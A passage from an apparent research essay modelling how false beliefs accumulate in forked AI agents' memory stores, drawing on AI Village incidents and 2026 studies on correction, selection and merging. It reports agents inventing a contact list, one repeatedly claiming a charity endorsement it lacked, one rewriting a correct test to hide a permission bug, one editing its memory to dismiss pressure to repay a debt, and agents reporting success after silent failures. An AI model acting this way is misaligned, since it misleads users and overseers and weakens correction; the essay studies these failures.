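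Agents correct some false beliefs quickly. According to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 once announced that it would answer a reader's question on its blog, but the question was on another agent's blog. Sonnet looked for it, found nothing and reported the discrepancy 13 minutes later.

A false belief about a contact list lasted much longer. In 2025, while four agents were planning an event in San Francisco, OpenAI's o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that had never existed. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* reports that all four agents searched for the list for four days, although several people told them it did not exist. One agent had created an empty file with the list's name, and another tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox. The agents' own work thus left traces of the list, just as the price-list agent's 30 nights of waiting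 produced records that seemed to confirm its rule.

An organiser later had to correct a similar belief about lost sign-ups. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) quotes him as saying that one agent had probably hallucinated it and all of them had then recorded it in their memories. Any fork of these agents would have inherited these beliefs, though the agents themselves didn't get them from a parent.

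A correct entry in an agent's memory doesn't necessarily override a false one. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how the charity Heifer International declined to use a benefits calculator that the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the reply was "social proof" of the tool's value. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection and kept both that and Sonnet's claim in its memory, but over dozens of emails it began writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Tekofsky leaves open whether this was confusion or something closer to lying. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the agents had recorded the supposed endorsement as an essential part of all future outreach, and that the claim was still growing at the end of the campaign.

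Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the longest-lasting belief, which was that a hostile adversary was causing its computer troubles. It was already reporting an "attack" on its files on 25 May 2026. On 22 June the organisers asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) recounts how those agents persuaded Gemini to run two simple network tests before changing its firewall. Both tests succeeded, and Gemini withdrew its claim.

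| False belief | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| A reader's question was on the agent's own blog | 13 minutes | The agent looked and found nothing |
| A list of 93 contacts existed | Four days | The agents gave up after a fruitless search and repeated corrections |
| A charity had endorsed the agents' tool | To the end of the campaign | No correction reported |
| An adversary was sabotaging the agent's computer | At least four weeks | Two network tests, at other agents' urging |

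Agents seem to drop a false belief soon after acting on it leads to a clear failure. Sonnet opened its blog and the question wasn't there. Gemini expected things to go wrong, and they often did, mostly because it clicked in the wrong places, so every failure looked like further evidence for its belief. Other errors have no visible effect until someone inspects the memory store. In *Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact*, the developer חן took an agent offline on suspicion of an attack and found only four days later, from its database, that the agent had stored its own wrong answer.

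Correcting Gemini's memory did not fully correct its behavior. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the correction was still in its memory a week later, but that it now blamed software bugs for its difficulties. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile from November 2026, says the retraction "didn't hold for long" and that the agent still blames its tools before checking. In 2025 it had already spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. The tendency probably comes from the model's weights. If so, every fork on the same model has it and can produce a similar false note even when its memory starts without errors.

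Some notes also make later corrections less likely to succeed. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day looking for an imaginary document and thought the people who told them it didn't exist were gaslighting them. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that praised those agents for trusting their collective experience.

Newer models have shown similar behaviour. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 owed a debt on a prediction market, and another agent described the requests for repayment as a pressure campaign. floomf2653 reconstructed the episode from the public logs in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*. Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure over the loan. The next day it said it would not repay even if someone gave it the full amount. This is one viewer's interpretation, and some of the pressure was real, since someone had broken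 into the agent's account. But a fork that inherited such a line would have a reason to reject messages that could correct it.

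## When decline becomes irreversible

In Haigh's model a click is permanent because no mutation undoes an earlier one. Agents do correct some of the errors they inherit, so a lineage's fate depends on how quickly it corrects errors compared with how quickly it adds them. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

### Load with steady correction

Take a single-file lineage in which each agent inherits *L* harmful errors, corrects a share *c* of them and adds *U* new ones. If *t* counts the generations, the load follows

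*L*(*t*+1) = (1 − *c*) · *L*(*t*) + *U*

If no agent corrects anything, *c* is 0 and the load grows by *U* in every generation without limit. With any fixed *c* above zero, agents with more errors also correct more of them, so the load levels off at *L* = *U*/*c*, where an agent corrects as many errors as it adds. With *U* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, a lineage that starts without errors has 1 after the first generation, 1.8 after the second and about 4.5 after the tenth, and it settles at 5. A lineage that starts with 50 errors falls to the same level.

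Goyal and colleagues describe a similar balance between harmful and helpful mutations, but most helpful mutations die out by chance. In a lineage where each agent has only one successor, every correction passes to that successor, so correction doesn't depend on selection.

The closest we have to a measurement of *c* comes from the handover chains in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. When a note stated a rule wrongly, the next note stated it correctly in 16% of cases for gpt-6.1-sol and 20% for gpt-6-astra. In the other cases, the next note, which was short, either repeated the error or left the rule out. If errors leave a full memory store only through correction, then with the earlier estimates of 0.14 and 0.12 new wrong rules per handover, the load would settle at about 0.9 and 0.6 wrong rules respectively, in worlds with about six rules each. This is a rough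 guide at best, because a real store may have hundreds of notes on subjects that are harder to check.

The share of correct rules in these chains' notes also levelled off. For gpt-6.1-sol, a rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, and a missing rule appeared in the next note 14% of the time. At those rates, gains and losses balance when a little over half the rules are right. The actual notes stopped improving at 50%, when the chains were still losing rules but gaining others just as fast.

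*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) found no steady decline either, in an agent that rewrote its text memory over ten nights. Its recall stayed between 59% and 89% for questions from one to ten nights old, although a size limit on the memory removed a total of about 52 details. But ten rounds are too few to rule out a slow build-up of errors. In the model with *U* = 1, a lineage that corrects only 2% of its errors each generation eventually levels off at 50 errors, while one that corrects none keeps accumulating them, yet after ten generations the first has 9.1 errors and the second has 10.

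A correction may also fail to last. *KEEPER* describes one run of a small model on a simulated science task. The agent was in the kitchen with an empty pot, but its memory recorded that it was in the bathroom and that the pot held an unknown substance. One update corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot, although the agent had just observed that the pot was empty. The location later became wrong again, while the claim about the pot grew vague and then disappeared without being corrected. The researchers chose this run because it shows such errors, so it doesn't show how common they are. But if corrected errors often return, a *c* measured over one generation is too high.

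### When errors weaken correction

The share of errors that an agent corrects may itself fall as errors build up. The price-list agent that waits until 02:20 every night never tests whether an earlier upload would work. Suppose that each error in a store makes the agent about 5% less likely to correct any of the others:

*c* = 0.2 · e^(−0.05*L*)

A higher load now means more errors to correct but a smaller chance of correcting each. The number corrected per generation, *c* · *L*, rises to a maximum of 1.47 at a load of 20 and then falls.

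| Load | Share corrected | Errors corrected per generation | Change in load if *U* = 1 | Change in load if *U* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 0.99 | About 0 | +0.61 |
| 20 | 7% | 1.47 | −0.47 | +0.13 |
| 43 | 2% | 1.00 | About 0 | +0.60 |
| 60 | 1% | 0.60 | +0.40 | +1.00 |

With *U* = 1, a lineage that starts without errors settles at about 7 errors. Between 7 and about 43, it corrects more errors than it adds, so the load falls back toward 7. Above about 43, it adds more than it corrects, and the load keeps growing even though the agents work exactly as before. A single consolidation that added 40 errors would push a settled lineage over this threshold.

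If *U* is above 1.47, corrections can't keep up with new errors at any load, so the load keeps growing wherever it starts. This can take a long time to show. With *U* = 1.6, the load reaches 10 after 13 generations but takes roughly another 110 to reach 30, because corrections nearly keep pace between those loads. An operator who watched the lineage for 50 generations might well conclude that the load had settled.

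Returning to better habits may not rescue a lineage that has crossed the threshold. At a load of 60, it corrects only 0.6 errors per generation, so the operator would have to bring *U* below 0.6 just to stop the rise. With *U* = 1, the operator could instead delete about 20 errors, after which the lineage would recover by itself. Restoring an older copy of the store would also work. Unlike a back mutation, these repairs can be made on demand, so the decline is irreversible only for a lineage without outside help.

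As *c* approaches zero in this model, the load's growth approaches *U* per generation, the rate without correction. The load can grow faster than this only if errors produce more errors, for example through regeneration. Suppose each error leads to an average of *r* new ones per generation and *c* stays at 0.2. With *r* = 0.1 and *U* = 1, the load settles at 10 instead of 5. If *r* is greater than *c*, the load never levels off and its growth compounds.

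Mutational meltdown has a threshold too, but it depends on reproduction. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, a study of the Amazon molly, gives the number of clicks needed to start a meltdown as

log(1/*R*) / log(1 − *s*)

where *R* is the largest number of offspring that one individual can effectively produce. With *R* = 10 and *s* = 0.1, this comes to about 22 clicks. Up to then, members have offspring to spare and the population keeps its size. *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* divides the whole process into three phases. Mutations first build up quickly while the population grows, then the ratchet clicks at a constant rate while the population stays the same size, and finally the population collapses.

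The agent model with *U* = 1.6 has a similar fast start, long slow stretch and renewed rise. But the agents lose their ability to correct errors, whereas a population in meltdown loses individuals. A closer parallel is what *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* calls mutational drought, in which a shrinking population produces too few of the new mutations it needs to adapt. The study found that this shortage does more to drive populations to extinction than the build-up of harmful mutations does. Similarly, in the agent model, the supply of repairs dwindles while *U* stays constant.

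### Does correction weaken in real agents?

No study has measured how *c* changes with the number of errors in a store. But Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, found that agents check less as they gain experience. They had six models schedule events, manage tasks and send mail with simulated services, then changed one detail of a service without notice. In one case, a calendar's field for participants was renamed from "attendees" to "guests". The definition the agent could see listed the new name, but an agent that had used the old one typed "attendees" again. The calendar accepted the request but stored the event without participants, and the agent reported success to the user.

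Agents with no experience of a service looked up its documentation whenever the field names were available only there. Agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. When the documentation was complete, the success rate after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

This supports the idea of weakening correction, but the experience was correct when the agents gained it, so checking declined with the amount of experience, not with the number of errors. The fall also slowed down. If each further task had done as much damage as the second and third, success after ten would have been about 10%. The slowdown matters because the runaway requires correction to fall almost to zero. If *c* never dropped below 2%, a lineage with *U* = 1 that passed the threshold of 43 would settle at 50.

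An agent can also fail to check a note because it has too many to choose from. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six inherited notes and let them look up the sources of two. One note forbade repeating a certain discount, but a later record had withdrawn the ban. The agents looked up that note about one time in five, and in the main run 77% of their decisions followed the outdated ban. When they looked it up, they always followed the newer record. When the note's text left out the ban, agents checked it about 70% of the time, so they seem to have treated a firm prohibition as settled.

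With four lookups instead of two, agents chose the outdated note 89% of the time instead of 17%. A lineage tends to move in the opposite direction, because its store grows while the time for checking may not. Suppose an agent adds 20 notes per generation, one of them false, and rechecks 10 old notes at random. The number of false notes then grows steadily and without limit, by about two thirds of a note per generation, even though the agent keeps correcting errors and false notes stay at about 3% of the store. The memory files in *Is this machine playing?* grew roughly in proportion to time, and the agents rarely deleted anything.

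Operators can sometimes raise *c* with little effort. Nakayashiki added one sentence telling agents to prefer notes that state a limit on an option they are considering. In a store where such a limit was out of date, this raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points. Adding the date of the newest source made little difference. Xu and colleagues likewise found that announcing an update raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling agents to read back what the service had stored and fix any mismatch raised it to 91%, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

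A lineage can also inherit the habit of checking its results. In another test, Xu and colleagues wrote the record of the earlier task themselves and included a step in which the agent read back its result. Agents that received this record read back their own results in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after a task they had done themselves, and their success rate rose to 88%. A fork that inherits records of careful work may therefore correct more errors than one that inherits only the successful calls.

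Whether a real lineage is above or below a threshold like 1.47 also depends on what counts as an error. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) measured errors in memory updates and found that, with the most reliable method it tested, 8.08% of updates left out something important, 0.14% distorted something and 0.01% invented something. At those rates, an agent that makes 50 updates between forks would add about 0.08 false entries and make about 4 omissions per generation. Omissions are also harder to correct, because they leave no entry for a successor to question. The test only covered recording information the agent was given, and agents that infer rules from their own work probably write more false notes.

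### Keeping the best of several forks

An operator can also fork *N* copies of a store, let each do a generation's work and keep only the best. Suppose that new errors follow a Poisson distribution with an average of *U*, that no agent corrects anything and that the operator can see every error. A copy avoids new errors with probability e^(−*U*). The lineage gets worse only if all *N* copies gain at least one error, which has a probability of

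(1 − e^(−*U*))^*N*

This event corresponds to a click.

| Forks per generation | *U* = 1 | *U* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 5 | 10% | 77% |
| 10 | 1% | 60% |

Selection among ten forks almost stops the ratchet when each copy gains one error on average (*U* = 1), but does little when each gains three. With *U* = 3, the operator would need about 90 forks to reduce the probability that every fork gains an error to 1%, and each further increase of one in *U* nearly triples that number.

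Selecting more often requires far fewer resources. If *U* = 3 over 300 tasks, comparing the ten copies after every 100 tasks reduces *U* to 1 per round. The copies do the same total work, but the probability of at least one click over the 300 tasks falls from 60% to 3%. However, the operator has to judge the copies three times, and each round discards what the nine rejected copies have learned unless the operator merges their stores.

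In practice, operators can judge copies only by their test scores, which are noisy. Suppose that a copy without new errors completes 80% of its tasks and that each error lowers this rate by 3 percentage points. If the operator tests each copy on 100 tasks, luck typically shifts a score by about 4 points. With ten forks and *U* = 1, the copy with the highest score then has at least one new error about 28% of the time, compared with 1% if the operator could count errors directly. Testing each copy on 1,000 tasks reduces this to about 3% but requires 10,000 test tasks per generation.

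*DarwinX* (2026), a system that evolves the software around a model, repeats its tests because one lucky run can look like a gain in ability. Before a new variant can become an ancestor, the system also retests it on tasks that its lineage had already solved. An operator of forked agents could retest them in the same way to catch lost notes.

Repeating tests doesn't help with errors that the tests never reveal. If 30% of new errors are hidden in this way and *U* = 1, the chosen copy gains an average of 0.3 hidden errors per generation, however many copies compete. The lineage then accumulates about three hidden errors in ten generations, even if the tests reveal every other error.

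Selection may even favour a harmful note if the note helps on the tests used to compare forks. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4.7, which had repaired ten outdated software tests and noted that it should fix the test rather than the code. The agent later came across a correct test that failed because a permission check was broken. It noticed the bug, but followed its note and rewrote the test to allow users with an unknown role to delete things. Without the note, it left the test alone and reported the bug. An operator who compared forks on outdated tests would have had good reason to keep the one with this note.

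Strong selection then spreads the fault to every agent. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), new agents inherited altered prompts from existing ones. In 8 of 10 runs with selection on token use, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the 10 runs without selection. The experiment didn't measure inherited errors, but a hidden fault in the founder's prompt could have reached the whole population in those 8 runs.

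### Testing old notes and gaining new ones

An agent can correct a false note by testing it, if it has the means. One agent in *Is this machine playing?* had recorded that the rock on its simulated island could not be put down. It later tried again from higher ground and succeeded. Using the rock as a step, it reached the island's highest point, which it had failed to reach an hour earlier. The correction came from a chance attempt rather than a planned review of old notes.

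Agents are less reliable when a test seems to confirm what they expect. The same agents concluded that a ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation has no aerodynamics, and the agents had compared throws that were not alike. A wrong explanation like this may do no harm for a long time, so the agent has little reason to recheck it.

Agents also acquire useful notes, and a single good one can outweigh many mild errors. After 30 hours on the island, agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on its highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents without experience. When the researchers erased one technique from an agent's memory, it built two towers, down from six.

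However, the gain doesn't cancel the errors. Two of the experienced agents built towers lower than any built by an agent without experience. Later notes are also likely to help less, because an agent finds the most valuable ones first if they are easy to find. If the load keeps growing, performance may rise for many generations before it falls. The mouse clones' birth rates also rose before they fell, although for a different reason, so an early improvement is not evidence that a lineage is safe.

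### Selecting single entries

Selection among clones accepts or rejects a whole genome. Similarly, an operator who keeps the best of ten forks keeps that fork's errors along with its useful notes. But a memory store consists of separate entries, so a person or a rule can accept or reject each one individually. This removes much of the handicap that Muller saw in asexual reproduction, without requiring a second parent.

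Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compare such decisions to the selection that breeders practise. They distinguish four ways to decide which memories last:

- A system may simply keep whatever its agents write.
- It may apply principles written by people, and enforce them automatically.
- It may keep what improves the results of a test or another measure.
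- A person or a governing body may approve each entry.

They argue that automatic tests suit qualities a system can measure. Human approval, they argue, suits qualities such as honesty and good judgement, but it is slow and depends on whether the person knows the subject. They don't rank these methods. In their design, each agent keeps a private memory for its own role, and only entries for the shared memory need evidence and approval. When a correction replaces a shared entry, the old version stays on record so that later agents can see what was wrong with it.

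Cuadros and colleagues draw their evidence from one running system of agents. Before the system had an approval process, a memory file contained three plausible but false entries that survived until someone audited the file. They don't know the total number of entries, so they give no error rate. By late April 2026 the system had 12 records of events, 10 of them approved, and 8 approved principles. Its reviewers had also rejected a faulty version of the registry that tracks these records and then accepted a revised one.

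The approval process did not prevent all mistakes. One agent later invented an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the incident and approved a new principle that agents should abstain rather than make something up. In the model's terms, the incident was a new error, and the principle was meant to lower *U*. Cuadros and colleagues do not claim that the principle worked, and they did not compare their system with any other. Their paper shows that people can select entries one at a time and keep a record of their choices, but not how much this reduces the load.

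In the invented example, if a reviewer catches two thirds of false notes before they enter the store, *U* falls from 3 to 1. With ten forks and a perfect judge, the probability of a click then drops from 60% to 1%. The difficulty is the reviewer's workload. If each of the ten forks writes 50 notes per generation, someone has to check 500 notes, or 50 if they check only the winning fork's. The reviewer must also recognise false notes, and some, like the rule about 02:20, look reasonable.

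### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeatedly forked agents, let each generation work, and counted the errors that its successors inherited. The handover chains come closest, but they had no branching or selection, and each successor received only a short note. The simulated market had branching lineages and selection, but the agents inherited prompts, which nobody checked for false beliefs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* followed notes through ten rounds of updates, but did not fork the agents or check whether the notes were true.

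Tools for a direct test exist, including the Amazon system of Eisenach and colleagues. The experiment would need an artificial world with known rules, like those in the handover chains but with perhaps 100 rules instead of six, so that a memory store could hold many errors. Researchers would let one agent build up a store, then copy that store to start 20 single-file lineages, as many as Brito and colleagues used for their single-celled organisms. Every agent would do the same number of tasks and consolidations before the next fork, and only its memory store would pass to its successor. After each generation, the researchers would check every note against the rules and record which errors were new, which were inherited and which had returned after a correction.

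Fifty generations of this would show whether the load rises steadily or levels off, but they might not reveal a threshold far above the starting load. To look for one, the researchers could plant 10, 20, 40 or 80 errors in copies of the same store and measure how the load changes over a single generation. With the invented numbers, a store with 40 errors would lose 7 if agents always correct 20% of them, lose about 0.1 if errors weaken correction as in the model above, and gain 1 if agents correct nothing. This test is much easier with agents than with animals because hundreds of forks can start from an identical store.

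Two further groups would separate the possible causes. In one, the researchers would fork ten copies per generation and keep the one that scores best on ordinary tasks, to find out how much selection slows the build-up and which errors it misses. In the other, a single agent would do the same total work without forking. Since copying adds no errors, its error load should match that of the lineages. Any difference would probably come from the old conversations, which the unforked agent still has and a fork does not.

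With 20 tasks per generation, the 20 lineages would need 20,000 tasks over 50 generations. This scale is feasible, since the study of handover chains ran more than 25,000 short games. If there is a ratchet, the error load would keep rising in nearly all the lineages, though more slowly under selection, and there would be few corrections at any load. If the stores with many planted errors improved by themselves, the load would level off instead, and the result for 80 errors would show whether the lineages could still recover from a very bad generation.

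## Merging the memories of separate forks

Each memory store discussed so far has a single parent. An operator who runs several forks side by side can also merge their stores, which is analogous to recombination. In organisms, even occasional recombination can stop the ratchet, although it doesn't lower the average mutational load by itself.

### How recombination rebuilds the least-loaded class

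Suppose the ratchet has just clicked, and the best members of a population now carry four harmful mutations each instead of three. Two of them mate, and their eight mutations are all in different genes. If the child gets each gene from either parent with equal probability, it inherits four mutations on average. But about 36% of such children inherit three or fewer, which restores the lost class, and selection can then favour it.

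Hodač, Klatt and colleagues (2019), in *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation*, measured how often recombination occurs in buttercups of the *Ranunculus auricomus* group, which make most of their seeds without sex. They found seven recombinants among 107 offspring of three mother plants, an average of about 6% per mother. This figure is rough, because one of the mothers had no recombinant offspring. They then modelled a clone in which every plant carries the same harmful mutation. With 6% recombination, plants without the mutation reappear within one generation, and the mutation dies out after 138 to 246 generations, depending on how strongly selection acts against it. They estimate that without recombination, the ratchet would click every 32 to 3,570 generations in a population of 1,000, depending on the formula used.

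Because these plants have six sets of chromosomes, the mutation can disappear even though every plant has it. A plant with a damaged copy of a gene usually has sound copies too and can pass those on when it reproduces sexually. A memory store with only one note on a subject has no other copy to use if that note is damaged.

Bacteria are a closer match, since they usually have one copy of each gene. Many take up loose DNA from their surroundings and use it to replace some of their own. Takeuchi, Kaneko and Koonin (2013), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, simulated this with loose DNA that came only from dead cells. Cells with more mutations were more likely to die, so the average transfer brought in more harmful mutations than it removed.

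Frequent enough transfers still stopped the ratchet. In populations of 100,000 and a million, the build-up of mutations fell sharply at about one transfer per hundred cells per generation when the ratchet was slow, and at about one per ten cells when it was fast. The least-loaded class can't die out if transfers recreate roughly one of its members in every generation, even though other transfers make other cells worse.

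Transfer, like other recombination, could not repair a mutation that had spread to every cell. DNA left over from before the mutation could have helped, but only if it lasted more than about a thousand generations.

Takeuchi and his colleagues also split the population into 16 groups. Without transfer, the split sped up the ratchet, because chance has more effect in small groups. But when transfers were frequent and all the groups drew on one pool of DNA, the split population could resist the ratchet better than an undivided one of the same total size. Different groups lost different genes, so a sound version of each gene usually survived in at least one group.

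### Merging two stores

Suppose the price-list agent's store contains two harmful errors, one of them the rule about 02:20, when the operator starts two forks from it. Over the next month, Fork A wrongly notes that supplier B's prices include tax, and Fork B wrongly notes that supplier C sends its list on Mondays. Each fork has a correct note on the subject the other got wrong. Each store now contains three harmful errors, and the result of merging them depends on the method.

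| Method | Harmful errors in the merged store |
|---|---|
| Keep every entry from both forks | 4 |
| Choose one fork's version of each entry at random | 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 |
| Check each disagreement and keep the correct version | 2 |

The random method, a blind merge, drops both new errors with probability 1/4, but on average it leaves three errors, the same as in each parent. Like recombination, it needs selection to be useful. If the operator makes ten blind merges, there is a 94% chance that at least one lacks both new errors, but the operator then has to find it with noisy tests.

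A merge that checks entries can drop the new errors from both forks every time. Comparing the stores reduces the work. If the parent had 500 notes and each fork has changed 20, at most 40 notes need checking.

None of these methods removes the two inherited errors. Both forks have the same rule about 02:20, so comparing them doesn't reveal that it is wrong. An inherited error shows up only if one of the forks has corrected it. In the earlier model, an agent corrects 20% of its inherited errors per generation. If two forks do so independently, there is a 36% chance that at least one corrects a given error, and with ten forks the chance is 89%. Each correction creates a disagreement, and a checked merge can then carry the correction into the merged store.

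Checked merging can therefore remove new errors and spread corrections. In an example with invented numbers, each of two forks adds one error per generation (*U* = 1), and 30% of one fork's new errors also arise in the other. With a perfect checker, the merged line gains only the 0.3 errors per generation that both forks make and corrects 36% of those it inherits, so its load settles at about 0.8 errors instead of 5. The result depends heavily on how often two forks make the same mistake.

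### Voting among forks

A checker that can't test a disputed note might ask a third fork and go with the majority. If each of three forks is wrong about a subject with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. With five forks it falls to 0.9%.

However, forks don't err independently. All three inherit the parent's errors, so they vote unanimously for any false note it passed on. They also share the same weights, so they tend to draw the same wrong conclusion from similar evidence. In the puzzle experiments of Zhang and colleagues, an agent whose notes were repeatedly rewritten lost the ability to solve some puzzles, and these were the same puzzles in every run.

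Repeated runs of one model can agree almost completely. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) studied models that vote on people's behalf. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served group of voters.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

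*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and three forks are worth 1.9. The number can never exceed 1/ρ. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, with a correlation of only 0.1 a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

This formula describes how much the vote varies, not how often the majority is wrong. Suppose that all the forks reach the same conclusion, right or wrong, on 30% of subjects and err independently on the rest. A majority of three is then wrong 5.0% of the time instead of 2.8%, and no number of forks can bring this below 3%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar floor from a model fitted to the votes of 28 language models. The floor exists only if shared causes sometimes make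 most voters wrong. According to *Odds Law*, if these causes only add noise, extra votes still bring the majority closer to the truth, but more slowly.

Forks that run on different models may not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Model Capability Dominates* also found that giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy did not help.

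Voting also doesn't account for how much evidence supports each version. If two forks have always waited until 02:20 and a third has uploaded a small file at 02:00 without trouble, the third fork is right, and its one record should count for more than the other two votes.

### One cultural parent or several

Researchers who study culture have found a similar advantage in having more than one parent. In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) modelled a skill that an individual either has or lacks. Each member of a new generation tries to learn it from one random member of the old generation, its cultural parent. If the parent has the skill, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, which the researchers assume is always below 1. When a share *x* of one generation has the skill, a share *px* of the next will have it, so the skill dies out. With *p*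 = 0.9, it falls from 100% of the population to 35% in ten generations. Further attempts with the same parent only slow the decline.

If each learner instead makes *n* attempts, each with a different random parent, the share in the next generation is

1 − (1 − *px*)^*n*

and the skill can persist whenever *pn* is greater than 1. With two parents, any *p* above one half is enough. At *p* = 0.9, the skill settles at about 99% of the population.

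The model assumes a very large population and a skill that individuals rarely discover on their own. Enquist and his colleagues also calculated that, with *p* = 0.9, a skill each individual learns from one parent would survive only if it lengthened its owner's life by more than 11%. Individual discovery could keep such a skill in 90% of the population only if about 47% of individuals would find it without being taught.

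A lineage loses notes during an agent's work rather than in copying, so for forks *p* is better read as the probability that a correct note survives a generation's work. In the handover chains with gpt-6.1-sol, the rates of loss and rediscovery implied that a little over half the rules in a note would be right in the long run. If each successor could read notes from two parents, about 98% would be right at the same rates. This assumes that the parents lose rules independently and that the successor can tell right rules from wrong ones.

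If nobody checks entries, merging can make matters worse, because a second parent helps false notes survive as well as true ones. Suppose 1% of a large group of stores contain a particular false note, each new store combines two random parents, and each parent's copy of the note is passed on with probability 0.9. After ten generations, 93% of the stores have the false note. With one parent per store, the share would have fallen to about 0.35%.

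Abrams (2014), in *Coherence, Muller's Ratchet, and the Maintenance of Culture*, showed that when the skill gives a survival advantage, the one-parent model is mathematically equivalent to a simplified Muller's ratchet with two classes, the members with the fewest harmful mutations and everyone else. A failure to learn corresponds to a harmful mutation. Because both models assume that a descendant can never regain what its line has lost, Abrams argues that the conclusion doesn't hold for habits that people easily pick up again or replace.

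He also asked why skills such as long division survive when many people seem to learn them from a single teacher. He suggested that people learn related ideas from others and can use them to rebuild a missing piece. In his model, a person learns two related ideas from different parents, each with probability *p*, and can work out one from the other with probability *r*. Both ideas persist if *r* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 0.25 when *p* = 0.8. If both come from the same parent, they still die out, but more slowly.

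Merged stores could benefit in the same way. Suppose one fork has lost the rule about splitting large price lists, but another has noted that the server drops uploads above 50 MB. An agent that reads that note can work out the lost rule.

### Systems that share experience between lines

Several systems from 2026 let agents share experience, and most did better than isolated agents. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) evolved programming agents that rewrite their own software. Two parents pool their code changes, logs and test results before each produces a successor. The researchers compared this system with an earlier design in which each agent learns only from its own lineage.

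| | Isolated lines | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|
| Success on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Success on Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Key tools in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Rounds needed to repair a planted bug | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Both designs produced about the same number of agents. The isolated lines had discovered the four tools that their best agent lacked, but the tools never reached it.

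The planted bugs come closest to testing whether sharing repairs new errors. The researchers damaged one agent's software and paired it with an undamaged agent from the same parent group. The repair was quick, as expected from recombination, since the partner still had a working version. But each design had only five trials, and software bugs often cause obvious failures. When an agent has a false note instead, its partner may not have a correct version, or may be unable to tell that its own is better.

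*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a shared folder of past attempts, notes and reusable skills. On a task to speed up a program, a single agent cut the running time to 1,350 processor cycles, and four agents with a shared folder cut it to 1,103. The four made about ten times as many attempts, but that doesn't explain the whole gain, because in a separate comparison they also beat the best of four independent runs on all three tasks.

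*MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shared memory more selectively. Four agents did household chores in different simulated rooms, each keeping its own local memory. The software turned suitable entries into general rules, counted how many episodes supported or contradicted each rule across all the agents, and put the well-supported rules into a global memory. In rooms with unfamiliar layouts, agents completed 89.6% of chores with local memory alone, 97.1% with global memory alone and 97.9% with both.

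The software chooses rules by a cautious lower estimate of their success rate, because the raw rate would count one success out of one as 100%. The estimate rises with the number of episodes, and the software admits a rule if its estimate is at least 0.35. One success out of one gives 0.27, which is too low, while two out of two gives 0.42. Compared with using raw rates, this cut the global memory from 736 rules to 426 and raised success by 2.3 points in familiar layouts and 1.4 in unfamiliar ones.

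This kind of filter would not stop the rule about 02:20, because waiting was followed by a successful upload on all 30 nights, which gives an estimate of 0.92. Counting successes removes rules that rest on too little evidence, but not rules that no agent has tried to break.

The amount each agent reads also matters. When Liao and colleagues gave agents a fixed set of five local and five global entries instead of choosing entries to suit the situation, success fell by 11 points in familiar layouts and 16 in unfamiliar ones. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), which shares memory between the agents of different users, got better results from a smaller common memory when each agent consolidated its own experience before sharing it.

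These studies measured success, not the number of false notes, so they can't show whether sharing reduces that number. A system could improve because useful notes spread, even if false notes spread too.

### Contradictions and lost context

*MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that matches entries by comparing each incoming claim with those already in the store. It checks whether two claims have the same content and scope, how similar their meanings are, and whether one contradicts the other. It then adds the incoming claim, merges it with an existing one, links the two, records a conflict, or rejects the incoming claim as out of date.

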